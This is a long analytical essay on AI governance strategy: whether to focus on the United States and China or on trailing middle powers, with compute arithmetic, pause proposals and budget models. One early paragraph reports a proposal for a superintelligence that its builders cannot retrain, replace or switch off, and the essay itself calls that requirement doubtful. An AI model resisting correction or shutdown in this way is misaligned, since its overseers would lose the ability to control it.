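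The essay recommends that middle powers use the United States' need for their help against China as leverage. They could host data centers in exchange for guaranteed access to the best models, invest in the companies that make those models, and use so much American AI that cutting them off would be expensive. Access might be enough to keep them prosperous, because AI needs factories, skilled people and trusted brands to produce most of its value, and most of these are outside the United States.

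They would also need a credible response if Washington refused access. The essay suggests threatening to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Later they might demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centers if the United States broke the deal. An American government seems very unlikely to agree to this. The threat to side with China is more plausible, but carrying it out would seriously harm countries that rely on America for their defense.

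As a fallback, the middle powers could insist that any superintelligence be designed to refuse to help anyone crush them. According to the essay, such a promise is binding only if the United States cannot retrain the AI, replace it or switch it off, and Americans may reasonably regard that as insane. Other countries would also struggle to verify the promise.

If this view is right, trailing states won't become leaders even on longer timelines, and they will lose bargaining power every year as the United States pulls ahead. They would matter mostly in the next few years, while the leaders still need their factories and diplomatic support. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2045 might therefore have a reason to work with Japan or the Netherlands now instead of waiting.

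### What decides between the two views

Followers catch up if their effective compute grows faster than the leaders', and fall further behind if it grows more slowly. Suppose that the leader starts with R₀ times as much as the follower, and that their totals grow by factors of g_L and g_F each year. After t years the ratio is

R(t) = R₀ × (g_L / g_F)^t

To draw level in T years, the follower needs g_F / g_L = R₀^(1/T). The table gives this ratio for different starting points.

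| Leader's initial advantage | To draw level in 3 years | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 times (roughly China's position) | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 times | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

If the leader's effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a follower with a hundredth as much must grow 19-fold a year to catch up in a decade. To catch up in three years, it would have to grow 56-fold a year. Over twenty years, a modest advantage in growth is enough, but the follower has to keep it up the whole time.

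By the same arithmetic, longer timelines could also widen America's lead. If its advantage over China in effective compute grew by just 20 percent a year, a sevenfold advantage would become 43-fold in ten years. With America's effective compute growing twelvefold a year, China's predicted lag would increase from about nine months to 18.

The leaders will have to slow their present growth in compute well before 2029 unless AI makes the economy grow fast enough to support it. Quadrupling compute every year, when chip performance per dollar improves 1.4x a year, requires nearly tripling spending each year. If the five American companies' capital spending grew that fast from $700 billion in 2026, it would exceed $16 trillion in 2029, roughly half the size of today's American economy.

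An economy growing that fast would already have transformative AI, or something close to it. So if there is still no transformative AI by 2040, the leaders' compute has probably been growing much more slowly for years, which would have given followers a chance to gain ground. The argument that a lead compounds is therefore strongest on short timelines, when most followers have no time to catch up anyway.

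Slower growth among the leaders would not be enough for followers to catch up, because they would also have to keep investing while AI looked disappointing. China might do so, since it treats its chip industry as a national mission. Europe's record is less encouraging. In early 2025 the EU announced a goal of €20 billion for AI gigafactories, but the tender that opened in July 2026 offers at most €10 billion of public money.

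The number of new chips each country adds should show fairly early whether China is gaining on the United States. If methods spread equally to both countries, China gains whenever it adds more than about one unit of computing power for every seven the United States adds.

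## What changes if the leading states slow down

If a lag of a few months is enough to rule a state out, the case for ignoring France may also be a case for ignoring China, which is two to eight months behind the United States. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind ends an 18-month takeoff with AI that is about a fifth as useful for research as the leader's. Ruling out China would leave only the United States, or perhaps only the few companies there that build the best models.

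One reason to include China is that it might still win the race. A better reason is that a long pause would need China's consent, since China could overtake the United States if the United States slowed down. But this second reason creates a problem for premise 2, because a pause long enough to be useful would also give other states time to catch up.

### When the argument picks two states

Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who has built AI systems for the US government, offer a way to sort the possibilities in Sullivan and Feldman's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article for *Foreign Affairs*. They ask three questions:

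- Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or will it level off for a long time, leaving "bounded and jagged" systems that are superb at some tasks and poor at others?
- Can rivals easily copy a breakthrough, for example by theft or distillation, or is catching up slow and expensive because it takes hardware, expertise and data?
- Is China racing to the frontier, or is it concentrating on using AI and planning to copy American advances later?

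The answers combine into eight possible worlds. The last column of the table applies the argument for concentrating effort to each world, which Sullivan and Feldman do not do.

| World | AI | Catching up | China | States the argument picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | United States and China |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | United States |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Neither |
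| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | United States, briefly |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Neither |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Neither |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Neither |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Neither |

Only World 1 clearly supports concentrating on the United States and China, because either could reach superintelligence first and nobody else could follow quickly. In World 2 the United States is alone at the frontier. It also leads in World 4, but only until others copy its work, and Sullivan and Feldman warn that some other actor could even overtake it. In World 3 superintelligence spreads so fast that the United States would have to work with its allies as well as with China to keep it from rogue states and terrorists.

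Worlds 5 to 8 have no takeoff, so there is no short period in which the leading states could settle the outcome for everyone. World 5 comes closest to justifying a focus on the United States and China, since they would still be competing to innovate. But even there, much would depend on whose systems other countries adopted, and those countries' governments would influence that choice.

The number of worlds in each group is not evidence of how likely those worlds are. Someone who expects a fast takeoff soon will mostly expect World 1 or World 2, and whether to concentrate on two states or one then depends on whether China is racing. The evidence on that is mixed: Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers cared more about spreading AI through the economy than about building AGI, yet Moonshot releases models that are within months of the frontier. Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would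 start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence, but in World 2 that would probably be too late.

Even in World 2, trying to influence the US government isn't necessarily the best approach. Sullivan and Feldman point out that it neither owns the leading laboratories nor decides what they build. It influences them through export controls, purchasing, permits and signals to investors. Someone who wants to change what happens inside a laboratory might do better to approach the company.

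The worlds Sullivan and Feldman describe can also change. Tighter export controls make catching up harder, and whether Beijing races depends partly on how fast it thinks AI is advancing. Sullivan and Feldman ask only about China because it is the main competitor today, and they say the framework would need to change if others emerged. A long pause could allow other competitors to emerge.

### Why a long pause needs China

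A leader that stops can expect its closest follower to catch up and keep going. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in "a couple of years".

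The six months may be an underestimate, because China's present lag is about that long and Gan's follower needs a year to close a lag of that size. After catching up, the follower would still need some further, unknown time to reach superintelligence. Kokotajlo believes Chinese progress mostly piggybacks on American progress. He told Rodriguez and Cox that the United States should therefore regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

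A pause can begin without China's consent, but it needs that consent to last much longer than China would take to catch up. The same is true of every other state. A six-month pause might need only the United States, while a two-year pause would also need China. A ten-year pause would need the consent, or at least the containment, of any state that could reach the frontier in that time.

This reason for including China holds in more worlds than the fear that China will win. The reason is weakest in World 2, where Sullivan and Feldman think the United States could comfortably slow down by itself. But a long enough American pause would give China time to change its mind.

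### Plan A

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down. It describes what the group thinks should happen, not what it predicts. In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The scenario starts when an American president proposes joint regulation of AI to China in the late 2020s. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, China accepts partly because it shares America's worries about losing control, and partly because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie. Because neither country trusts the other, they take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centers that each side's inspectors can monitor.

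In the scenario where the United States and China slow down, AI development continues below a ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, they pause once AI is roughly as capable as the best human experts and use it to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. The slowdown lasts about a decade, but the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

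Alexander thinks the biggest danger of going too slowly is that the deal will collapse, as arms control treaties have. If it did, the two countries would resume the race with far more computing power than before. The plan therefore makes each country's new data centers easy for the other to destroy, for example by putting Chinese ones in Canada and American ones in Mongolia.

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the agreement would eventually expand beyond the leading states to every country with a major AI program or part of the chip supply chain. Each country would regulate its own companies and could check on the others. Alexander describes a less equal arrangement, in which the other countries are observers with hardly any vote. They follow the rules and in return get data centers, access to the AI and a share of the wealth it creates. Alexander adds that including them "isn't strictly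 necessary", because no other country can do much with AI.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations instead of as countries with interests. The plan also predicts that worldwide participation will be "surprisingly easy", which Friedman thinks assumes away many political conflicts. The criticism is fair, because Canada would be agreeing to host data centers that another power was ready to bomb, and might want more than observer status in return.

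Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the plan has no proper way to make decisions. The signatories would ban a training practice if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", considered it unsafe. Under that rule, the United States and China would presumably decide nearly everything at first. But clout can shift over a decade, especially if other countries acquire advanced AI.

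Plan A puts the chance that it or something similar will happen at 5 to 20 percent. Even if it happened, Kokotajlo would expect about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

### MIRI's agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. Their proposed agreement, published in November 2025, would stop AI from becoming more capable but let people keep using existing models. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, less than a tenth of what GPT-4 took, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

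The United States and China would start the agreement and run it through an Executive Council that decides unanimously. Other states with great power or special leverage over AI could join the council later. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests starting with smaller steps, such as a joint promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, followed by secure communication channels and advance notice of major training runs.

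The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want time for alignment research to build a record of success. Governments would also need time to prepare for problems such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, during which it would have to help ensure it could not later build superintelligence.

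MIRI asks much more of other states than Alexander's version of Plan A does. Coalition members would impose the same limits at home, admit inspectors to suspected sites within 24 hours, and forbid their citizens to help with banned research anywhere in the world. In return, they could use the coalition's computing clusters for permitted purposes. Countries that stayed out would get no advanced chips. If they tried to build superintelligence, they would face sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on the facilities involved.

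MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares this to a military alliance between former enemies who face an urgent common threat. Kokotajlo similarly compares Plan A to the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War. Both comparisons assume that leaders in Washington and Beijing are very frightened of AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these leaders are not frightened enough today.

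### How a slowdown helps everyone else catch up

Delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 weakens premise 2, because a state three years behind would have no chance of catching up by 2030 but plenty of time to do so by 2040. Plan A aims for other companies and countries to reach the frontier, because Kokotajlo wants no small group to control the best AI. In the plan, companies in several countries have AI at the permitted level by the time of the mid-2030s pause.

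The time a state would need to reach a frozen frontier depends on its share of the leader's effective compute and on how fast its own effective compute grows. The table applies the formula for converting compute ratios into time. In the second column, every year the follower quadruples its chips and training efficiency triples. In the other columns, the follower adds no chips and only its methods improve.

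| Follower's share of the leader's compute | More chips, efficiency up 3x a year | No new chips, efficiency up 3x a year | No new chips, efficiency up 1.5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seventh | 0.8 years | 1.8 years | 4.8 years |
| One hundredth | 1.9 years | 4.2 years | 11.4 years |
| One thousandth | 2.8 years | 6.3 years | 17.0 years |

The formula gives a lag of 1.9 years for a state with a hundredth of the leader's compute, which agrees with Scher and colleagues' estimate of a couple of years for the next closest developer. A ten-year pause would bring many such states to the frontier if they could keep buying chips and had capable researchers, a factor the formula leaves out.

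With more states at the frontier, more governments would have to enforce the rules. One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines how enforcement might fail. India's leading company publishes a way to make its AI smoother to use, and a lenient Indian regulator approves it. Academics then notice that the model has also become smarter, and that the company left out details they would need to reproduce the method. The American regulator has 200 staff and is busy with complaints about European and Brazilian models. Before it makes any progress with the Indians, European and American companies have copied the method. The reader doubts that governments could more than halve the speed of AI progress this way, and expects the countries most willing to bend the rules to gain an advantage.

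The story is invented, but it shows why India's regulator could matter a great deal if Plan A worked. Even if concentrating on two states is the right way to reach a deal, the effort may need to include other states to maintain it.

A deal is unlikely, which limits how much this weakens premise 2 overall. If the chance of Plan A is 5 to 20 percent, the premise is unaffected in at least 80 percent of cases, unless some other slowdown occurs. But people working on a US-China deal have more reason than most to care about India, France and South Korea, because a successful deal would give those countries time to catch up.

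### Whether a shortage of chips would hold them back

MIRI replies that many of the problems posed by states outside the agreement disappear "if they simply don't have the chips". If the United States, China and their close allies refused to sell to an outsider, it could hardly replace their whole supply chain. Its existing chips would also wear out, and another reader of Plan A believes most last only about five years.

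The table suggests that cutting off chip supplies would help a lot but might not be enough for a long pause. For a state with a thousandth of the leader's compute, a cutoff extends the catch-up time from 2.8 years to 6.3, by which time most of the state's chips might have failed. A state with a hundredth of the leader's compute would need only 4.2 years, so it could catch up before that happened. If efficiency improved by only 1.5x a year, neither state would catch up before its chips wore out.

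Slowing the search for better methods is as important as controlling chips. If efficiency tripled every year, a single home computer could do the work of a 16-chip cluster after about three and a half to four and a half years, based on MIRI's estimate that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers. Monitoring data centers would then not be enough, so MIRI would make research into more efficient training illegal. It concedes that a rogue state might eventually use better methods to cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips, but thinks this would take many years.

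Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach to research. It makes companies publish their methods, partly to give them less reason to invest in finding new ones, and tries to get most progress from additional computing power. Regulation is also supposed to slow the search for better methods. But every published method is available to states outside the deal. Plan A accepts this because openness makes unsafe practices easier to spot.

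The chip shortage also depends on the cooperation of some trailing states. MIRI's researchers list Taiwan and the Netherlands among the key players, which seems closer to the truth than Alexander's dismissal of the chipmaking places outside the United States and China as "client states kept on very short leashes". The Dutch government would have to stop ASML from selling to outsiders for as long as the pause lasted, possibly for decades. It might well do so under American pressure, but it deserves some attention because it could end the pause by approving a shipment.

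### Whether secret projects would stay small

A country could also sign the agreement and cheat. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and calculates that a project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion. In its scenario, the AI Futures Project gives such a project a less than 10 percent chance of staying hidden and advancing fast enough.

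The hidden chips, 1.5 percent of the world's total, would still amount to about 257,000 H100-equivalents by Stanford HAI's count, three times as many as in Huawei's data center at Horinger. The project would need to become 67 times as efficient to have as much effective compute as all the world's chips provided when the deal began. That would take 3.8 years if efficiency tripled annually, or a decade if it improved by only about 1.5x a year. The estimate of more than a decade is therefore plausible only if the deal greatly slows the search for better methods, or if an intelligence explosion takes much more compute than the world's chips provided at the start of the deal.

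A reader of the scenario objects that China would gain from cheating even if its secret project failed, because the deal would still slow down the United States. But the deal would also slow down China's companies, and it could end if the cheating were discovered.

The risk of cheating is mostly a reason to watch the United States and China. Their governments have the most chips to hide and know the most about how to use them, and the reader who worried least about secret projects could not think of anyone else able to conceal 100,000 chips. Other states matter more as places to hide someone else's laboratory. MIRI warns that members might move forbidden research to countries outside the agreement, so even a small state with no AI ambitions could weaken the agreement by hosting it. MIRI also warns that a few researchers who emigrated could give a foreign program a big boost. Only thousands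 or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

One reader of Plan A suggested relying less on policing research and instead destroying the means of making advanced chips, including the factories and the most advanced lithography machines. The reader estimates that if the deal then collapsed, it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train cutting-edge AI again. One of the scenario's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, though a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter more if nobody else had many. The proposal would also require the Netherlands to shut down much of ASML and Taiwan to shut down much of TSMC. The United States and China could pressure both governments, but would need their consent unless they used force.

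## How to divide effort when the timeline is unknown

Other countries should get some governance effort even if American and Chinese decisions will probably settle the outcome. In the invented example below, trailing states get about a tenth of the total, or about 4 percent if the person dividing it is fairly sure that transformative AI is near. Most of that tenth is for worlds where AI arrives late, so people who favor concentrating on the two leaders can argue for doing so now and turning to other countries later. The strength of that argument depends on how much of the work in other countries can wait.

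### Why the most important place doesn't get everything

Premise 4 was that effort does the most good where the outcome is decided. That may be true for the first hundred people who work on US policy but not for the next person.

The value of one more person trying to influence a government depends on how likely each timeline is and how much leverage the person would have in it. Leverage is higher when the government is likely to decide the outcome, is open to influence, and has few people already trying to influence it. Premise 3 covers only the first of these conditions.

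Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, proposes that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. Going from 10 people to 20 then helps about as much as going from 100 to 200. Under these logarithmic returns, one more person adds less as the problem gets more crowded. Their value is proportional to 1/x, where x is all the effort the problem will get before the deadline.

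### A budget with invented numbers

In an example where all the inputs are made up, a funder gives short timelines a 40 percent chance, medium timelines 35 percent and long timelines 25 percent. The funder also guesses how often trailing states would decide the outcome in each case, and assumes that the United States and China decide it the rest of the time.

| Timeline | Probability | Chance that trailing states decide the outcome | Probability × chance | Share of the trailing states' total |
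|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40% | 2% | 0.8% | 8% |
| Medium | 35% | 10% | 3.5% | 33% |
| Long | 25% | 25% | 6.25% | 59% |
| All | 100% | | about 10.6% | 100% |

Let q be the overall chance that trailing states decide the outcome, and x the share of the budget that goes to them. With logarithmic returns, the funder wants to maximize

q ln(x) + (1 − q) ln(1 − x)

The maximum is at x = q, so trailing states should get about 10.6 percent of the budget. A funder who weighted the three timelines at 80, 15 and 5 percent would give trailing states about 4.4 percent.

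The exact share matters less than avoiding a very small one. Under the same formula, giving trailing states 5 percent instead of 10.6 does as much damage as losing 2.5 percent of the whole budget. Giving them 25 percent is like losing 6 percent of it, and giving them 1 percent is like losing 15 percent. (The formula breaks down near zero, where it makes the damage infinite.)

The argument would justify putting all effort there only if returns to effort didn't diminish at all. The next table keeps q at 10.6 percent and varies how quickly returns diminish.

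| Value of one more person when total effort doubles | Best share for trailing states |
|---|---|
| Stays the same | 0% |
| Falls by 29% (square-root returns) | 1.4% |
| Falls by half (logarithmic returns) | 10.6% |
| Falls by three quarters | 26% |

Nobody has measured which row is right for AI governance. Someone who thinks thousands more people could work in Washington without being any less useful should favor something close to the top row.

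These are shares of the whole field's effort. If 95 out of 100 people work on the United States and China and five work on trailing states, the next person is worth about 2.2 times as much working on a trailing state. If the split is 80 to 20, the next person is worth about 2.1 times as much working on the United States or China.

The example also assumes that all governments are equally easy to influence. If the same proportional increase in effort achieved three times as much in trailing states, their share would rise to 26 percent; if it achieved a third as much, it would fall to just under 4 percent. Uncertainty about tractability therefore matters about as much as the difference between the two funders' timelines.

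There are further omissions:

- **Overlap.** Someone in The Hague who works on export rules for chipmaking machines is also affecting what China can build. The example counts that person only under trailing states.
- **Minimum size.** There are more than 190 countries, and eleven people out of a hundred can't cover them. They would have to choose two or three.
- **What counts as the outcome.** Dangers that begin once anyone has a certain capability need local preparation, whoever leads.
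- **Leverage over time.** The example assumes that effort is equally useful in every timeline. Forethought's estimates made it somewhat more useful in 2035 than in 2027, but many people believe the opposite.

### Planning for a date or for a distribution

In 2022 Siméon Campos argued that a difference of more than a couple of years in timelines should change what people work on, and he used 2030 as the dividing line. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* gives a similar list of work, without fixed dates. The table shows when each of them thinks a kind of work is most useful. Campos's percentages are his confidence that the work does better on those timelines than on the others.

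| Work | Campos | Delaney |
|---|---|---|
| Policy inside AI companies | AI before 2030 (75%) | Very short timelines |
| US government policy | AI after 2030 (65%, for national governments generally) | Nearly all timelines |
| China | AI after 2030 (80%, for building an AI safety community) | Medium and long timelines |
| Middle powers | | Medium and long timelines |
| Growing the AI safety community | AI after 2030 (90%) | Medium to long timelines |

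Both lists partly conflict with the argument that short timelines favor focusing on both the United States and China. Delaney groups Chinese domestic policy with the middle powers, as work whose benefits come later. Campos doubted that even US policy could help much before 2030, because public opinion and lawmaking move slowly, and preferred to work with the companies. One critic replied that governments might still fund and direct private developers, as they do with cyber weapons.

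Campos's percentages can't be used to divide a budget, because someone can be 80 percent sure that work in China does better on long timelines without knowing how much better it does.

Another critic objected to having "a timeline" at all, because people's forecasts are so spread out that moving the median by two years changes the chance of AGI by any given date by only a few percentage points. The critic also worried that false certainty about dates would be used to justify risky projects. Campos agreed that large funders should consider the whole distribution, and said he wanted them to fund AI safety in China even though his own timelines were fairly short. But he thought individuals and small organizations would do better to pick a year by which to solve their part of the problem.

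The philosopher Toby Ord has reached a similar position, which he calls "broad timelines". He argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in either a short or a long timeline. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he gave 2038 as his median for AI that could take over the world and that at least doubles the pace of science, but he couldn't rule out its arriving within nine months.

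Ord's example in that interview was whether to build a European alternative to American AI. There would be no point in trying if transformative AI were two years away, but if it were ten years away, "it could be the most important thing". Given this kind of uncertainty, he suggests that people specialize while the community as a whole covers the range of possible timelines. In the budget example, about eleven people in a hundred would work full-time on trailing states, which would be much more useful than having all hundred spend half a day a week on them.

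One reply to Ord accepted broad timelines but still argued that most people should focus on short ones. It gave a 25 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research in less than two and a half years, and a 50 percent chance in less than five. It also argued that work aimed at short timelines remains useful if they turn out to be long, whereas work aimed at long timelines often comes too late if they turn out to be short.

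This is only partly true for governance. A method for testing dangerous models, developed for an American agency in 2027, could be just as useful in Seoul in 2035, but close ties to the current administration will be much less useful by then. Ord also worries that people will stop believing in the risk if too many years pass without the predicted changes.

Delaney thinks the reasons for acting on short timelines are somewhat stronger overall. If timelines are short, fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, and today's knowledge will still apply. It is also easier to switch from short-timeline work to long-timeline work than the reverse. The case for long-timeline work is that many people in the field are still junior and will have more influence later, and a future US administration may be more open to regulating AI.

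Delaney's compromise is to plan for the 30th percentile, the date by which a person thinks AI has a 30 percent chance of having arrived. In the budget example, that date falls within the short timeline, so a funder who planned for it alone would give trailing states 2 percent instead of 10.6. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic and says people should in theory weigh all the timelines.

### When the important decisions happen

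Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, an essay in Coefficient Giving's newsletter, proposes forecasting when people will make the most important decisions instead of when AI will reach some level of ability. These dates can be quite different. According to the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt sees a 50 percent chance that AI research will be fully automated by March 2031. But he endorsed putting 40 percent of the importance of all decisions after 2036. If humans remain in control of AI, they will still have to decide how to use its abilities.

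The essay then adjusts for leverage. It counts effort as three times as useful if the decisions come before 2029 as if they come between 2029 and 2036, and a third as useful if they come later. One reason is that more people, including world leaders, will be working on the problem if it takes longer to arrive. Another is that people can direct their effort better when the decisions are near, since they probably know which companies and countries will be involved.

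| Period | Importance of decisions | Leverage | Importance adjusted for leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Suppose trailing states decide 2 percent of the outcomes before 2029, 10 percent from 2029 to 2036 and 25 percent after that, as in the budget example. They would get 14.8 percent of the effort under Greenblatt's weights, and the leverage adjustment would reduce this to 8.5 percent.

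The result depends heavily on the adjustment, which is the weakest part of the calculation. Multiplier took the multipliers from a 2024 internal survey on a slightly different question, and concedes that they may be "totally wrong".

The essay applies its method to someone choosing between a policy job now and a two-year master's degree that would make them 40 percent more effective. If AI arrives in seven years, the two options are equal, because five years of work after the degree would accomplish as much as seven years without it. The degree is clearly the better choice under Greenblatt's weights, but the worse one after the leverage adjustment. Someone deciding whether to spend two years learning how the Japanese or Korean government works faces much the same choice.

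Ord suspects that people who work on AI risk may already be putting too much of their effort into short timelines. The *Multiplier* essay suggests that the field's current division of effort isn't far from the adjusted weights. Delaney wants someone to find out how the effort is divided. Until someone does, neither impression deserves much confidence.

### Work that cannot wait

In the budget example, 59 percent of the case for funding trailing states comes from the timeline that leaves the most time to prepare. The funder could therefore spend the whole budget on the United States and China for the first few years. If the short timeline then passed without transformative AI, the probability would be 58 percent for the medium timeline and 42 percent for the long one. The trailing states' share of the budget would rise to about 16 percent, and the funder could start paying it then.

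This would be the right plan if money could buy the work whenever it was needed. Some work can be bought quickly, as when a government worried about cyberattacks hires a security company within months. But a new research institute needs time to find good people, and officials need time to learn whose advice to trust. Suppose a country has ten specialists in AI policy and needs 100, and their number can grow by 25 percent a year because each new person needs someone experienced to learn from. Reaching 100 will take just over ten years, or more than thirteen if the funder waits three years before starting.

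Ord analyzed this problem in a 2014 paper on when to do different kinds of work on existential risk. One factor he considered was serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another. More money lets people do more things at once, but it doesn't help much if each step depends on the one before. He also thought work on growth and on choosing a direction was especially valuable early.

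Cotton-Barratt's paper shows how much growth in the amount of work can matter. It compared AI safety work for scenarios in which AI arrived within 20 years of 2015 with work for scenarios in which it arrived in the following 50 years. Median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute made early arrival 0.22 times as likely as late arrival. They made work aimed at early arrival 1.5 times as relevant, because people could see more clearly what would help. They also implied that late scenarios would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying the three figures gives 3.3, so on these estimates work on early arrival was about three times as valuable.

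Cotton-Barratt then assumed that work attracts more work, so that a 1 percent increase today leaves the total permanently 1 percent higher. The value of extra work then depends on how much people have already done, and the median estimate was that late scenarios had received three times as much work as early ones. The ratio became 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which made work on late arrival about 1.5 times as valuable. Only five researchers estimated most of these inputs, and they disagreed widely. But their estimates supported opposite priorities depending on whether Cotton-Barratt assumed that work attracts more work.

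This suggests that a funder who expects short timelines should still pay for a few slow projects in trailing states now, and choose ones that will train or attract other people. The same reasoning applies to China.

### Leicht's case for the middle powers

In January 2026 Leicht argued that AI safety advocates should work in middle powers for a different reason, to protect those countries from misuse of AI and from economic loss. He holds this view even though he accepts that two great powers will develop advanced AI and denies that anyone else can steer them.

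Leicht bases his claim that outsiders can't steer AI development mostly on their record so far. The EU has repeatedly delayed enforcement of its AI Act. Advocates celebrated a call at the United Nations for "red lines" on AI, but Leicht suspects most of the powerful people who make decisions about AI have never heard of it. He thinks rules with effects abroad work best when mid-level officials negotiate them quietly, as happened with Europe's data protection law, and that AI now gets far too much attention for that.

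The organizations Conjecture and ControlAI have described what real pressure would require, including middle powers threatening to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. Leicht praises their honesty but thinks it would be impossible to win support for the plan.

He also thinks these attempts do harm, because American opponents of AI regulation can dismiss it as a European import. Advocates in the middle powers also lose influence when they ask a government to use its limited bargaining power on a global cause.

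Forethought's essay on middle powers is more hopeful about using their leverage, but that leverage depends on threats that would do those countries great harm if they carried them out. Leicht's argument is strongest against laws and declarations that Washington can ignore, and weaker against cooperation that Washington wants, such as Dutch and Japanese limits on exports to China.

Middle powers that can't steer AI development can still prepare for its effects. Leicht expects criminals to target their populations early, because the people are rich and their governments pay less attention to AI. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) supports part of this, reporting that most decision-makers without access to the most powerful models lack the data, tools or networks to prepare for the next crisis. Leicht sees an opportunity here, because a government that can't regulate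 the models has little choice but to pay for defenses. Europe is rearming anyway and could include these defenses in its military spending.

The economic danger is that income will move from local workers to American AI companies. The US government could tax those companies and support people who lose their jobs, but a middle power would have much less to tax. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that when income moves from workers to AI agents, a treasury may lose half or more of the tax on it. He suggests relying more on corporate income tax, making it easier for workers to change jobs, and screening foreign bids for factories that AI will make more valuable. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) are fairly optimistic that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

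Someone who cares mainly about keeping AI under human control may wonder how a better tax system in Germany helps. Leicht answers that instability abroad leads the leading states to make worse decisions. A country that gets new technology before its neighbor may attack while it has the advantage, and desperate governments might cut off chip supplies. He admits that he can't explain step by step how building data centers in Japan, for example, would make superintelligence safer. His claim that people make better decisions in a stable world is plausible, but the value of that stability is very hard to compare with the value of another person in Washington.

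Much of Leicht's proposal would take no one away from Washington, because it mainly redirects people who already work in middle powers. That changes what the trailing states' tenth of the budget pays for, and could leave its size the same. But he also wants major funders to create new organizations and training programs for this work, and he acknowledges that talent and money are limited.

### The best case for concentrating anyway

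People who would concentrate on the frontier states can accept nearly all of this and reply that success there protects everyone. If an American company loses control of its AI, good cyber defenses and a sound tax system will not save South Korea. But South Korea benefits without doing anything if better rules in Washington help the company keep control. Defenses in South Korea mostly protect South Koreans, and their government has the money and the motive to pay for them. Donors should therefore save their money for work that no government will fund, such as persuading the leading states to restrain their own companies. Donors can expand into other countries later if timelines turn out to be long.

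This is a good argument against paying for another country's defenses, but a weaker one against paying for the first few people who could tell that country's government what to prepare for. A government has a motive to act only once it understands the danger, and Leicht complains that many don't yet. A few good advisers might redirect far more public money than they cost, and they take years to find and train.

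Not everyone can choose to work on a frontier state, since most US federal jobs require citizenship. *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers?*, a Canadian's response to Leicht, describes struggling to find any way to contribute except by winning a highly competitive job at an American organization. Someone in that position who works on Canadian policy diverts little or no effort from US policy.
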